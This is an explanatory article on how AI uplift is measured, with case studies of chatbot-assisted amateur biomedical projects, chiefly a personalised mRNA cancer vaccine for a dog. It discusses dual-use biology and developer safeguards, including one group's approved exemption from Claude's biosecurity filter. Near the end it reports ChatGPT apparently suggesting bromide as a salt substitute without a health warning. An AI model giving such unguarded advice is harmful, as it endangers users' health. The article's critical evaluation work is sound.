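# What amateur biomedical projects using chatbots reveal about measuring AI uplift

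## What uplift is and how it is measured

In 2026 several people without formal training in biology drew attention for biomedical results they reached with the help of chatbots. The best known is a Sydney entrepreneur whose dog, Rosie, received a personalised cancer vaccine, a treatment that prompts the immune system to attack one patient's tumour. He started the project with a chatbot, which raises the question of what AI lets untrained people do.

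*Uplift* is the improvement that access to AI causes in a person's performance, compared with what the same person or group achieves without it. The comparison is necessary because someone who finishes a hard task with a chatbot may owe the result entirely to the chatbot or not at all, and the finished task looks the same either way. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. It similarly defines such studies as measuring how far access to AI shifts human performance relative to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

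Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK government's AI institute uses the word to mean help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. RAND's broad sense is the useful one for amateur biomedicine. The word also misleadingly suggests improvement, since a study can find that AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

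### The baseline

The *baseline* is what people achieve without AI. A person without a chatbot still has search engines, textbooks and instructional videos, so most studies set the baseline at what people achieve with ordinary internet access. Comparing AI users with people who have none of these resources would overstate the uplift from AI.

Even the internet baseline is becoming less reliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, so people who are meant to be working without AI may still be using it. And if researchers let the baseline rise as AI spreads into everyday tools, each new model may seem to add little while the total gain since before chatbots grows large. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

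### Two ways to state the size of the gain

Suppose a study counts how many people complete a task. Write p0 for the success rate without AI and p1 for the success rate with it. The difference, p1 − p0, gives the gain in percentage points. The risk ratio, p1 / p0, gives the gain as a multiple, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome was often illness or death.)

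Here are two invented tasks, one hard and one fairly easy:

| | Without AI (p0) | With AI (p1) | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2 | 2.04 |
| Easier task | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 6 |

AI doubles the success rate on both tasks, but among 100 people it adds two successes on the hard task and 40 on the easier one. Even with AI, 96 of the 100 still fail the hard task. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends reporting both the ratio and the absolute difference, because clinicians and lay readers tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

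Which number matters more depends on who is asking. An increase of two percentage points makes almost no difference to one person deciding whether a chatbot will help them complete the hard task. But across 10,000 attempts it means 200 extra successes, and someone worried about misuse may consider even one unacceptable.

The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without AI, because the denominator is zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, treats such a result as infinite and as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a small study can record no successes even when the true rate is higher. If the true rate is 5%, a group of 20 people will produce no successes about 36% of the time.

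The table's last column gives the *odds ratio* because some trials report it and readers easily mistake it for a risk ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so on the easier task the odds rise sixfold, from 40/60 to 80/20, while the success rate only doubles. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* notes that they diverge as the two rates move apart and at least one of them passes 10%.

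### Randomisation and blinding

Researchers can estimate p0 and p1 with a randomised controlled trial, in which a computer randomly decides which participants get AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be roughly alike in talent, motivation and other traits, including those nobody measured. A gap in results too large to put down to luck is then good evidence that the AI made the difference. Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't would be a poor way to estimate p0 and p1, because keen, well-educated people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to succeed without them.

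A randomised trial of AI uplift supports a causal claim only about the people and model it tested, during the weeks it ran. Applying the result to other people, or to next year's model, takes further evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a claim within these limits. The template includes the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period, and the size of the change with its uncertainty.

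The comparison also works only if the control group doesn't use AI. Control patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug themselves, but anybody can open a chatbot at home. Cheating would tend to improve the control group's results and make AI look less helpful than it is.

*Blinding* means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received what, so that their expectations don't affect the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants in AI trials can't be blinded because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from participants' expectations of AI. Researchers can still blind the scorers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, mixed the laboratory samples from both groups before anyone assessed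 them.

### Intervals and statistical power

Results vary when a trial is repeated, so careful authors give a range around their estimate. Suppose 100 people try each invented task with AI and another 100 try it without, with the success rates shown in the table. A standard approximation then gives a 95% *confidence interval* for the risk ratio of about 1.5 to 2.6 on the easier task and about 0.4 to 11 on the hard one. The hard-task results are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by more than half to AI multiplying it by ten.

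The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to produce it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals the method produces will contain the true value. This doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that such misunderstandings are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

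A *credible interval* comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a stated view of which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. If one accepts that starting view and the statistical model, a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, which is the meaning people want.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Under common settings (80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a trial needs a little over 20 people per group to detect the rise from 40% to 80%, and about 1,140 per group to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. A trial is unlikely to put more than two thousand novices through weeks of laboratory work, so trials of very hard tasks will often find "no statistically significant difference". This result means only that the data would not be surprising if AI had no effect.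 The data might be equally unsurprising if AI had a large effect. Greenland and colleagues list "no effect" among the common misreadings of such a result.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power and lenient corrections for running many tests, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold for new claims ten times stricter than usual, because early false positives set bad precedents for a young field. Both recommendations require more participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and recommends detailed description of how people change their way of working when they have AI. This costs much less and is probably the better way to learn *why*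 AI helps or fails to. But description alone doesn't measure how large the uplift is, and anyone deciding on safeguards needs at least a rough estimate.

### Tacit knowledge and elicitation

Much of what a biologist knows is hard to write down. This *tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice or by watching others, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Chatbots work mostly through text, so they probably help less with these skills than with facts and planning, but this needs to be tested.

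*Elicitation* means getting a model to give the best help it can. One person might type a vague question and accept the first answer, while another explains the whole situation, uploads a photograph of the failed experiment and checks the reply against a second model. One of Hong's co-authors on the laboratory trial stressed in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a trial measures the model and its users together. A disappointing result may therefore come from a weak model or from people who haven't learned to use a strong one.

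To tell these apart, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies also have the AI do the task alone. If the model alone beats people who are using it, then better help was available and the people failed to get it. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well users do with a model now and how well they would do after several years of getting better at using AI. The difference matters particularly for safety decisions, because a company releasing a model has to consider the years ahead and a trial measures only how well users do now.

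### Why biology, and what a capability threshold is

Biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that much of what helps someone develop a treatment could also help someone develop a weapon. Many AI developers have therefore committed in published safety frameworks to testing their models for dangerous biological abilities, according to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Governments rely on such testing too. Paskov and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and to laws in California and New York that require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly.

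A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. For a while, developers could argue that a model was below the threshold by showing that it did worse than experts on biology tests. The METR post argues that this no longer works, because models now beat experts on most of those tests, and that rigorous trials with people have become necessary.

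Developers often phrase their thresholds in terms of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic on whether it would "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Neither phrase contains a number, so if a trial found a risk ratio of 1.5, or a gain of 15 percentage points, the developer would still have to decide whether that was "meaningful".

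### Four kinds of evidence

*Benchmarks* are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to the model alone. They are cheap to repeat, which makes them good for comparing models. With no user involved, they can't show whether a novice would know what to ask or would notice a wrong answer. Many also score a single reply, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this could mislead in either direction, since real users can question a model for hours. (Developers also run red-team exercises, in which people try to draw harmful help out of a model. These rarely include a comparison with ordinary tools, so they seldom measure uplift.)

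In *trials on computer-based tasks*, some participants get AI, others get only the internet, and everyone works on biology problems on a screen. The score reflects the user's clumsy questions and misplaced trust, as it should, but not their manual skill. A participant can write a correct plan for an experiment that they couldn't carry out. The Frontier Model Forum puts these trials in the same category as *trials in a laboratory*, but for untrained people the gap between the two is large.

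In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work, so tacit knowledge affects the results. The organisers still have to supply the laboratory, choose safe stand-ins for the tasks that worry them, limit outside help and stop after some weeks. They can also test only a few routes to a goal. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

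*Real projects* include much that trials leave out, including money, hired specialists, paperwork and a goal that the person badly wants to reach. A lay-led project is one that someone without formal training in the field starts and directs, regardless of who does the technical work. Such a project has no p0, because nobody can rerun a case like Rosie's with the same owner and no chatbot. Any judgement about what AI added therefore has to start from a close account of who did what.

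## The dog cancer vaccine: who did what, and whether it worked

Almost all the public information about Rosie's treatment comes from press releases and from interviews with her owner, Paul Conyngham, and the scientists who helped him. These accounts mostly match on the order of events but differ on who deserves some of the credit. Nobody has shown what made her largest tumour shrink.

### From diagnosis to the first injection

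Conyngham told the news agency AFP that he took Rosie to the vet three times before anyone recognised her illness, and that the vet twice said it was just a rash (Business Recorder, *One man, his dog, and ChatGPT*, 2026). A biopsy in 2024 revealed mast cell cancer, which is fairly common in dogs. Surgery, chemotherapy and a first course of immunotherapy (treatment that gets the immune system to fight the tumour) only slowed it, according to the University of New South Wales news release *Paul turns to AI to save his dog from terminal cancer* (2025). By June 2025, Rosie's vets expected her to live one to six more months.

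Conyngham had begun looking for alternatives in November 2024, when he asked ChatGPT how to design a drug against the cancer. The date comes from TBPN Digest's *Australian ML engineer used ChatGPT, AlphaFold, and genetic algorithms* (2026), a summary of his 16 March 2026 interview. ChatGPT suggested sequencing Rosie's DNA and pointed him to UNSW's Ramaciotti Centre for Genomics. The centre's director, Martin Smith, recalled the "weird" request to *The Australian*, in a passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian-links. In *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, Roberts reports that Smith hesitated because analysing a genome takes so much computing, and that Conyngham assured him he could handle it. Conyngham paid about A$3,000 for 300 gigabytes of data covering the tumour's DNA and Rosie's healthy DNA, which he could compare to look for the tumour's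 mutations.

He first wanted a drug that would block c-KIT, a protein that drives mast cell cancer in dogs. One computer search yielded a new candidate compound, but testing it in the laboratory and in animals would have taken too long. Another found an existing drug, but its manufacturer, a large American company, refused to supply it for compassionate use (use outside a trial by a patient with no good options left). Ma (2026), in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke*, calls this drug an immunotherapy. But a drug that blocks c-KIT acts on the tumour's own growth signals, so it can't have been the checkpoint inhibitor that Rosie received later.

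Conyngham turned to a vaccine in June 2025. It carried genetic instructions (mRNA) for *neoantigens*, pieces of protein that mutations had altered in Rosie's tumour, so that her immune system would learn to attack cells containing them. He emailed a half-page summary of his design to the UNSW RNA Institute. The institute's director, Pall Thordarson, led a team that had made hundreds of different mRNA molecules but never a cancer vaccine.

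About thirteen months passed between Conyngham's first questions to ChatGPT and Rosie's first injection. News reports often say the vaccine took less than two months, but that covers only the time from finished design to finished vaccine. Thordarson told Roberts that he, Smith and Conyngham had been talking for a couple of months before the design was complete.

He also needed a vet who had ethics approval to give an experimental treatment. POZ (2026), an American health magazine, reports that Mari Maeda, who founded the Canine Cancer Alliance in Seattle, put him in touch with Rachel Allavena of the University of Queensland. Allavena already had approval to test immunotherapies in dogs. Conyngham drove ten hours to her laboratory in the country town of Gatton, where Rosie had her first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February. Rosie also received a checkpoint inhibitor, an established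 type of cancer drug that lets immune cells attack tumours they would otherwise leave alone.

### Fame, relapse and a company

UNSW's June 2025 release attracted little attention. On 13 March 2026 *The Australian* reported that Rosie's largest tumour had shrunk by half, and within days news outlets around the world had covered the story. At the end of March Conyngham told AFP that the cancer was in partial remission. By then Rosie had needed another operation, and nobody knew how long she had left.

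She died before late August. Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), a 17 August release from the company Conyngham founded to make personalised vaccines for dogs, mentions that her cancer came back after a later surgery and that "her story may have ended". Six days later, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported her death more plainly in *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), which quotes Conyngham as writing that he lost his dog because he and his collaborators could not make the next vaccine fast enough. Neither account gives the date of her death.

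Conyngham had announced Gamgee on 11 August as a member of the summer group at the start-up programme Y Combinator. The $4 million came from a seed round, a new company's first sizeable investment, led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

### Who did what

Conyngham had no training in biology, but he had 17 years of experience in machine learning and data analysis, according to Dawn's *Tech entrepreneur develops AI-designed mRNA vaccine to save dog dying of cancer*. Ma describes him as an electrical and computing engineer who co-founded an AI company and served as a director of Australia's data science association. This background probably made him more comfortable than most dog owners with 300 gigabytes of data.

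Besides ChatGPT, he used Google's chatbot Gemini, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. The table lists the reported contributions.

| Who or what | Reported contribution | Conflict or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Conyngham | Started and directed the project, paid for the sequencing, analysed the data, chose the vaccine's targets, applied for ethics approval, recruited the scientists | Some accounts credit UNSW with the mutation analysis or with the vaccine's design |
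| ChatGPT | Suggested sequencing, immunotherapy and the UNSW centre; helped with planning, data analysis and paperwork | Roberts credits it with identifying the neoantigens, but no account separates its work from Conyngham's |
| AlphaFold | Predicted the shape of proteins, including c-KIT | Its prediction for c-KIT may have been poor, and may have mattered more for the abandoned drug than for the vaccine |
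| Grok | Helped with data analysis and, according to POZ, with the final design | Gamgee credits the design to ChatGPT and AlphaFold and leaves Grok out |
| Smith and the Ramaciotti Centre | Sequenced the DNA | Two Australian research bodies also credit the centre with analysing the mutations |
| Thordarson and the RNA Institute | Made the mRNA and packaged it for injection | Their conversations with Conyngham may have shaped the design |
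| Allavena and the University of Queensland | Held an ethics approval and gave the injections | Gamgee credits UNSW with giving the treatment |

The accounts conflict most over who designed the vaccine. Conyngham says he did. According to Ma, Thordarson "stepped in" and developed it from Conyngham's data. Rude Vulture, a site that retold the story, says the two men designed it together. The Daily Perspective's AI-generated article *Rosie's cancer vaccine shows promise, but headlines misstate what AI actually did* (2026) credits the design to UNSW and Queensland scientists in one place and the sequence to Conyngham in another.

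Thordarson is the best witness to who designed the vaccine, because he ran the laboratory that made it and had the most to gain from claiming the design. He credits Conyngham. "He used the AI program… to design the actual mRNA sequence," he told AFP, "and then he gave that information to us." He told Roberts the same, and said the "really special part" of the story was that someone without a background in biology, medicine or chemistry had done this. It is probably easier for him to credit Conyngham because "design" can mean several things. Conyngham seems to have chosen what the vaccine should teach the immune system to attack, while Thordarson's team used its existing methods to make an injectable vaccine based on that choice. A reporter could fairly describe either job as developing a vaccine.

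Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) and Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) both say that UNSW also analysed the mutations. They hardly count as two separate sources, because both organisations support the laboratories involved and published their statements on the same day, with nearly the same sentence about the analysis. Conyngham and Thordarson both describe Conyngham doing this work, though Thordarson also mentions sequencing work that Smith did "with him", so some of the analysis may have been joint.

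It is harder to establish how much of Conyngham's own share of the work the software did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) repeats his statement that he made the final design with Grok, but "made with" could mean anything from checking a draft to writing all of it. The Daily Perspective reports that AlphaFold gave its model of Rosie's c-KIT protein a confidence score of 54.55 out of 100. Kate Michie, a structural biologist at UNSW, publicly called that score low and warned that AlphaFold's output takes a lot of laboratory work to confirm.

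Nick Semenkovich of the Medical College of Wisconsin, who had no part in the project, told AFP in late March that the team had published no scientific details beyond a press release and interviews. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much AI had helped or whether the vaccine had worked as intended. At about the same time, The Decoder reported that Conyngham had released a write-up of his process. A write-up like that could settle some questions about credit, but showing whether the vaccine worked would take clinical evidence.

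### Whether the treatment worked

Rosie's largest tumour, on her hind leg, was the size of a tennis ball before treatment. *The Australian* reported that it had shrunk by half. Two days later Conyngham appeared on Australian television, and Moneywise traces the figure of roughly 75% that many outlets repeated to that appearance. In his interview the next day, he put the reduction at about 50%, judged by eye.

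The two figures could even describe the same tumour, because a round tumour that shrinks to half its width covers 75% less area in a photograph and has 87.5% less volume. None of these reports specifies whether width, area or volume shrank. Judging by eye is also unreliable for this cancer. Mast cell tumours release histamine, which causes swelling, so they can look bigger or smaller from one week to the next without any change in the number of cancer cells. They also sometimes shrink without treatment.

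Still, Rosie seemed to get better. In December she had little energy, and six weeks after treatment she jumped a fence at the dog park to chase a rabbit. Most of her tumours shrank, according to Ma, but one large tumour did not respond, and Conyngham began work on a second vaccine against it. The Daily Perspective reports that UNSW said in March 2026 that Rosie still had incurable cancer. Conyngham said on television that he had "developed a cure", but he told *The Australian* that he was "under no illusion that this is a cure" and believed the treatment had given her more time.

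The vaccine may have worked. In June 2025, Rosie's vets gave her six months to live at most, and she outlived that forecast. But she had already lived through nearly all of those six months when she got her first injection in December, so the forecast was too pessimistic before the vaccine could have had any effect. The forecast therefore can't replace a comparison with an untreated dog.

The main difficulty in judging whether the vaccine worked is that Rosie also received a PD-1 checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from using the protein PD-1 to switch off the immune cells attacking them. These drugs can shrink tumours without a vaccine, and The Decoder considers the inhibitor the most likely explanation for Rosie's improvement. Thordarson agrees that the effects of the two treatments are hard to separate, and told AFP that "we don't know for sure" what shrank the tumour.

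Rosie had already had immunotherapy before the project began, and it had failed. If that treatment was also a PD-1 inhibitor, its failure without the vaccine makes it more likely that the vaccine made the difference the second time. UNSW and AFP mention the earlier immunotherapy but don't identify it, so for now it is only weak evidence that the vaccine worked.

The vaccine may also have helped the drug work by stimulating Rosie's immune system generally, rather than by targeting her tumour's mutations. Steven Lin, a cancer physician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center who was not involved, told Roberts that ordinary COVID-19 mRNA vaccines can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors, even though they contain nothing specific to the cancer. If Rosie's vaccine worked this way, the months Conyngham spent finding her tumour's mutations, which is where he relied most on AI, would have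 added nothing to the effect. Lin thinks that personalisation may still give a better response and would like to see a larger study.

The tumour that didn't respond fits more than one of these explanations. It may have lacked the mutations the vaccine targeted, so an effective vaccine could have missed it. But tumours in the same animal can also respond differently to a checkpoint inhibitor. 新智元 reports that microscope images showed immune cells attacking Rosie's cancer, and either treatment could have caused this.

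A more telling test would look for immune cells that recognise the particular protein pieces encoded in the vaccine, since a checkpoint inhibitor isn't designed to target those pieces. POZ describes a small trial that did this in people, using a personalised mRNA vaccine for pancreatic cancer. Eight of the 16 patients developed strong responses to the encoded pieces. Six of those eight were still free of cancer after three years, while most of the other eight relapsed. Patients with stronger immune systems may do better anyway, so even this is not proof that the vaccine worked. According to TBPN Digest, Conyngham was planning to publish results from Rosie's blood. According to PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026), key facts about her case were still not public by August, including her tumour's grade, which indicates how aggressive it was.

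### What AI executives claimed, and Peltan's objections

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared the story when it broke. In late March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "amazing" and wrote that "this should be a company". He described meeting Conyngham as the "coolest meeting I had this week" and quoted him as saying that chatbots had given him "the power of a research institute". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that Conyngham had used ChatGPT and AlphaFold to create a vaccine protocol, and called this "a glimpse of the future".

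Weil's description of the work roughly matches Thordarson's, except that it omits Grok. But as The Decoder points out, neither Weil nor Altman mentioned that there was no evidence the vaccine had worked. The line about a research institute is also a strange one to highlight, because Conyngham had help from a research institute, a genomics centre and a veterinary school.

Some claims of novelty were also too broad. Thordarson told *The Australian* that this was the first personalised cancer vaccine designed for a dog. But vets already use vaccines made from a dog's own tumour tissue, though without strong evidence that they work. PYMNTS makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, saying Rosie's is believed to be the first mRNA cancer vaccine for a dog designed entirely by computer.

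The sharpest critic has been Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist who co-founded a biotech start-up. According to The Decoder, he sees no evidence that the AI-assisted work affected Rosie's cancer, because she was taking the PD-1 inhibitor at the same time. He also thinks all of the work could have been done without ChatGPT. He called the project "a story in search of venture money" and put the real cost of the treatment at $20,000 to $50,000.

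Conyngham answered the first objection by saying that a chatbot had also suggested PD-1 inhibitors. If so, AI may have helped Rosie even if the vaccine did nothing. But a chatbot recommending an established type of cancer drug is less surprising than the claim that made headlines, and it isn't evidence that the vaccine worked.

The UNSW scientists largely agree with Peltan about the evidence. "This was not a clinical trial by any means," Smith told AFP, adding that "it's not that AI cured cancer". They differ from him on AI's role. Thordarson credits Conyngham with using AI to find the vaccine's targets. Both sides could be right. Specialists have worked on personalised cancer vaccines for at least a decade and didn't need ChatGPT to do it, but uplift depends on whether Conyngham could have managed with a search engine.

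Peltan's claim about the cost is well supported. The A$3,000 cited in most reports paid only for sequencing, and POZ notes that scientists volunteered their time and resources for the rest. 新智元 puts the cost of the whole process at $20,000, the bottom of Peltan's range.

His point that personalised mRNA cancer vaccines had no clear success in large trials was true in March but is now out of date. 新智元 reports that in August Moderna and Merck announced that their vaccine had succeeded in a Phase III trial, the large final stage of testing, in patients with high-risk melanoma. An earlier trial in 157 melanoma patients had a control group, which Rosie's case lacked. Some patients received the vaccine with a checkpoint inhibitor and the others received the checkpoint inhibitor alone, so the researchers could attribute the difference between the groups to the vaccine. After five years, the risk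 of recurrence or death was 49% lower with the vaccine.

That makes it only somewhat more plausible that Rosie's vaccine had an effect, because these vaccines seem to work best when surgeons have already removed the tumour and the immune system has to deal only with what remains. Rosie still had large tumours when she was vaccinated.

Conyngham did raise venture money within five months of Peltan's remark, but this doesn't show that money was his motive. He started the project more than a year before it became famous, and according to Gamgee's release, he never intended to found a biotechnology company.

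### What Gamgee's trial could settle

Gamgee is running a clinical study in Australia with UNSW, the University of Queensland and the Garvan Institute of Medical Research. 新智元 reports that the study will enrol 30 dogs, which receive the vaccine free, and that more than 300 are on a waiting list. Gamgee wants to cut the design time to 48 hours and the cost of a full course of treatment to $2,000.

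Those targets follow from Conyngham's explanation that Rosie died because the next vaccine came too late. This assumes that the first vaccine worked and that a second would have too. If the PD-1 inhibitor shrank the tumour, a faster vaccine might not have helped her. Ashley Kalinauskas, whose company Torigen has treated about 2,000 animals with cancer immunotherapies, called the project "super cool" but expects it to be hard to apply to an everyday patient, because even a simplified version would take months of focused work.

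In Gamgee's release, Thordarson describes the study as a test of whether vets can deliver the approach safely and consistently. That is a sensible first step, but it won't show whether the vaccine shrinks tumours. Neither Gamgee nor 新智元 mentions a comparison group. If every dog gets the vaccine and some also get a checkpoint inhibitor, any tumour shrinkage will be as hard to interpret as Rosie's was. Giving all the dogs the checkpoint inhibitor and a random half the vaccine would be much more informative, though with 30 dogs it would detect only a large effect.

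## What success stories can and cannot show

Rosie's vaccine was the best known of several biomedical results that people credited to chatbots in 2026. These cases don't show that AI now lets ordinary people do a biologist's work, partly because of who ran the projects and partly because of how the public heard about them.

### Three other projects

In June 2026 Douglas Yao announced on X that he had used ChatGPT and automated equipment to develop a candidate drug for Alzheimer's disease at a thousandth of the usual cost. His 16 posts drew 1.45 million views in under two weeks, according to *为什么AI圈总是爆出“手搓新药”的神话？* (roughly, "Why does the AI world keep producing myths about homemade drugs?", 2026), a sceptical article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Yao has a Harvard doctorate in computational biology and more than ten papers in leading journals.

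The website of Pace Pharmaceuticals, Yao's company, credits all the laboratory work to Yao, his father, ChatGPT, the programming tool Claude Code and a liquid-handling robot. In Pace Pharmaceuticals' *PAC-832*, named after the compound, Yao writes that he built the laboratory in his parents' garage and that the drug improved memory in mice. He hasn't yet tested it in people. Huxiu points out that drugs that work in mice still need at least five to ten years of trials, and that over 90% fail.

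In September Yao showed off a vial of yellow powder, which he described as a schizophrenia drug designed by ChatGPT. *Man Announces That He Has Synthesized a New Schizophrenia Treatment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by then he had used AI to design several thousand molecules, taught himself the chemistry to make about a hundred of them, and begun testing those in cells and mice. He has paid for the work from his savings so far, but he has a clear financial interest in the attention. Huxiu reports that he transferred the Alzheimer's patents to Pace and wrote in 2025 that he needed to raise money. Pace's website says that "the first one person unicorn will be a pharma company" (a unicorn is a start-up worth over a billion dollars).

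The people behind another project knew far less biology. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), from Citrini Research, which sells investment analysis, describes how a group of five tried to design a drug with AI. Three had no scientific background and two had a little. They suspected that healthcare shares were cheap and wanted to know whether AI would change the industry. They expected experts to contradict one another, so they set aside $200,000 to find out for themselves.

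Citrini's first prompt triggered the biosecurity safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When the group asked for an exemption, Anthropic sent more than 60 questions about security measures that Citrini didn't have. The group ended up working at Anthropic's offices, on its machines, with an internal model more advanced than any available to the public. Anthropic and Citrini developed the prompt and four follow-ups together, according to Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026). The aim was to find small proteins that attach tightly to scorpion toxins, an early step towards a possible antivenom.

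Claude produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours and chose 180 for testing. Researchers working with it added 31 more. Two contract laboratories tested all 211, and 17 met Anthropic's standard for binding, as reported in EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that any of the 17 stops a toxin from harming cells or protects an animal. The laboratories charged just under $150,000, about three times the cost of the computing.

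Both organisations had something to gain. Citrini sells its articles and was looking for an investment idea, and Anthropic sells Claude. They published their accounts on the same day.

Conno Christou, who runs a company that sells AI automation to healthcare providers, used AI to question a diagnosis. According to Huxiu, which drew on a TechCrunch profile, a scan after his chemotherapy for lymphoma suggested that the cancer had come back. Christou gave Claude his scans, blood results, symptom notes and wearable data. Claude replied that the scan probably showed his thymus, a gland in the chest, growing back after chemotherapy. This is a well-known false alarm, and Huxiu cites a 2021 report of it in another lymphoma patient.

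Christou avoided radiotherapy that could have damaged his heart and lungs. But he had also consulted 12 leading doctors, and Huxiu reports that he followed a recommendation from one of them and used Claude to cross-check. This is one patient's account of one decision, and it is hard to tell how much Claude changed that decision.

### How lay the projects were

Huxiu examined Conyngham, Yao and Christou and concluded that none was an ordinary layperson, none worked alone and none of their stories spread for disinterested reasons. The article is labeled as personal opinion. Its first two conclusions hold up well, but the third is weaker. In Conyngham's case, the interest it identified in July belonged mainly to the AI companies that promoted him, since he didn't announce Gamgee until August. Huxiu also concedes that having an interest doesn't make someone a liar.

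A project can be more or less the work of an "ordinary layperson," depending on how much relevant skill its leader has and, separately, how much expert help the leader gets.

| Project | Leader's own skill | Expert help |
|---|---|---|
| Conyngham | No biology, but 17 years in machine learning and data analysis | Genomics centre, RNA laboratory, veterinary school |
| Yao | Doctorate in computational biology; self-taught in the chemistry | His father is the only other person Pace credits |
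| Citrini | Little or no science | Anthropic staff, two contract laboratories |
| Christou | Runs a health automation company; tracks his own health closely | Twelve doctors |

Yao had little help, but he had so much training that his project hardly counts as lay-led. The Citrini group had almost no training, but it had help from Anthropic's staff and enough money to hire laboratories. Conyngham's experience with data shows why a biology degree is a poor measure of relevant training.

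None of the four projects is a success by someone low on both scales, so they do not support the popular claim that AI lets an untrained person do this work alone.

### A failure, and why few others come to light

One documented case comes close to that description. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

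The man had been poisoning himself by accident. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that the advice concerned only the sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing table salt with a bromide salt he bought online. The bromide in his blood reached more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

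It isn't clear how much of this was ChatGPT's fault. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they suspect that ChatGPT had suggested bromide as a substitute for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. A newer model might do better. OpenAI told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. The man might also have found the same idea with a search engine, so his case lacks a baseline, as the success stories do.

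This failure came to light only by chance. The man at first told his doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. They worked out the cause from odd blood results and a call to poison control, and he explained his experiment only once he was getting better. Someone then had to decide that the case was worth writing up. It probably became famous because it was bizarre. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a *New York Post* headline for sensationalising a less dramatic medical report.

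Most failures are probably much duller. Someone asks a chatbot about a sick pet or relative, gets a plan, finds that no laboratory will help, and gives up. Nobody publicizes this kind of failure. The person may be embarrassed or grieving, and may not think of the chatbot as the reason the attempt went wrong.

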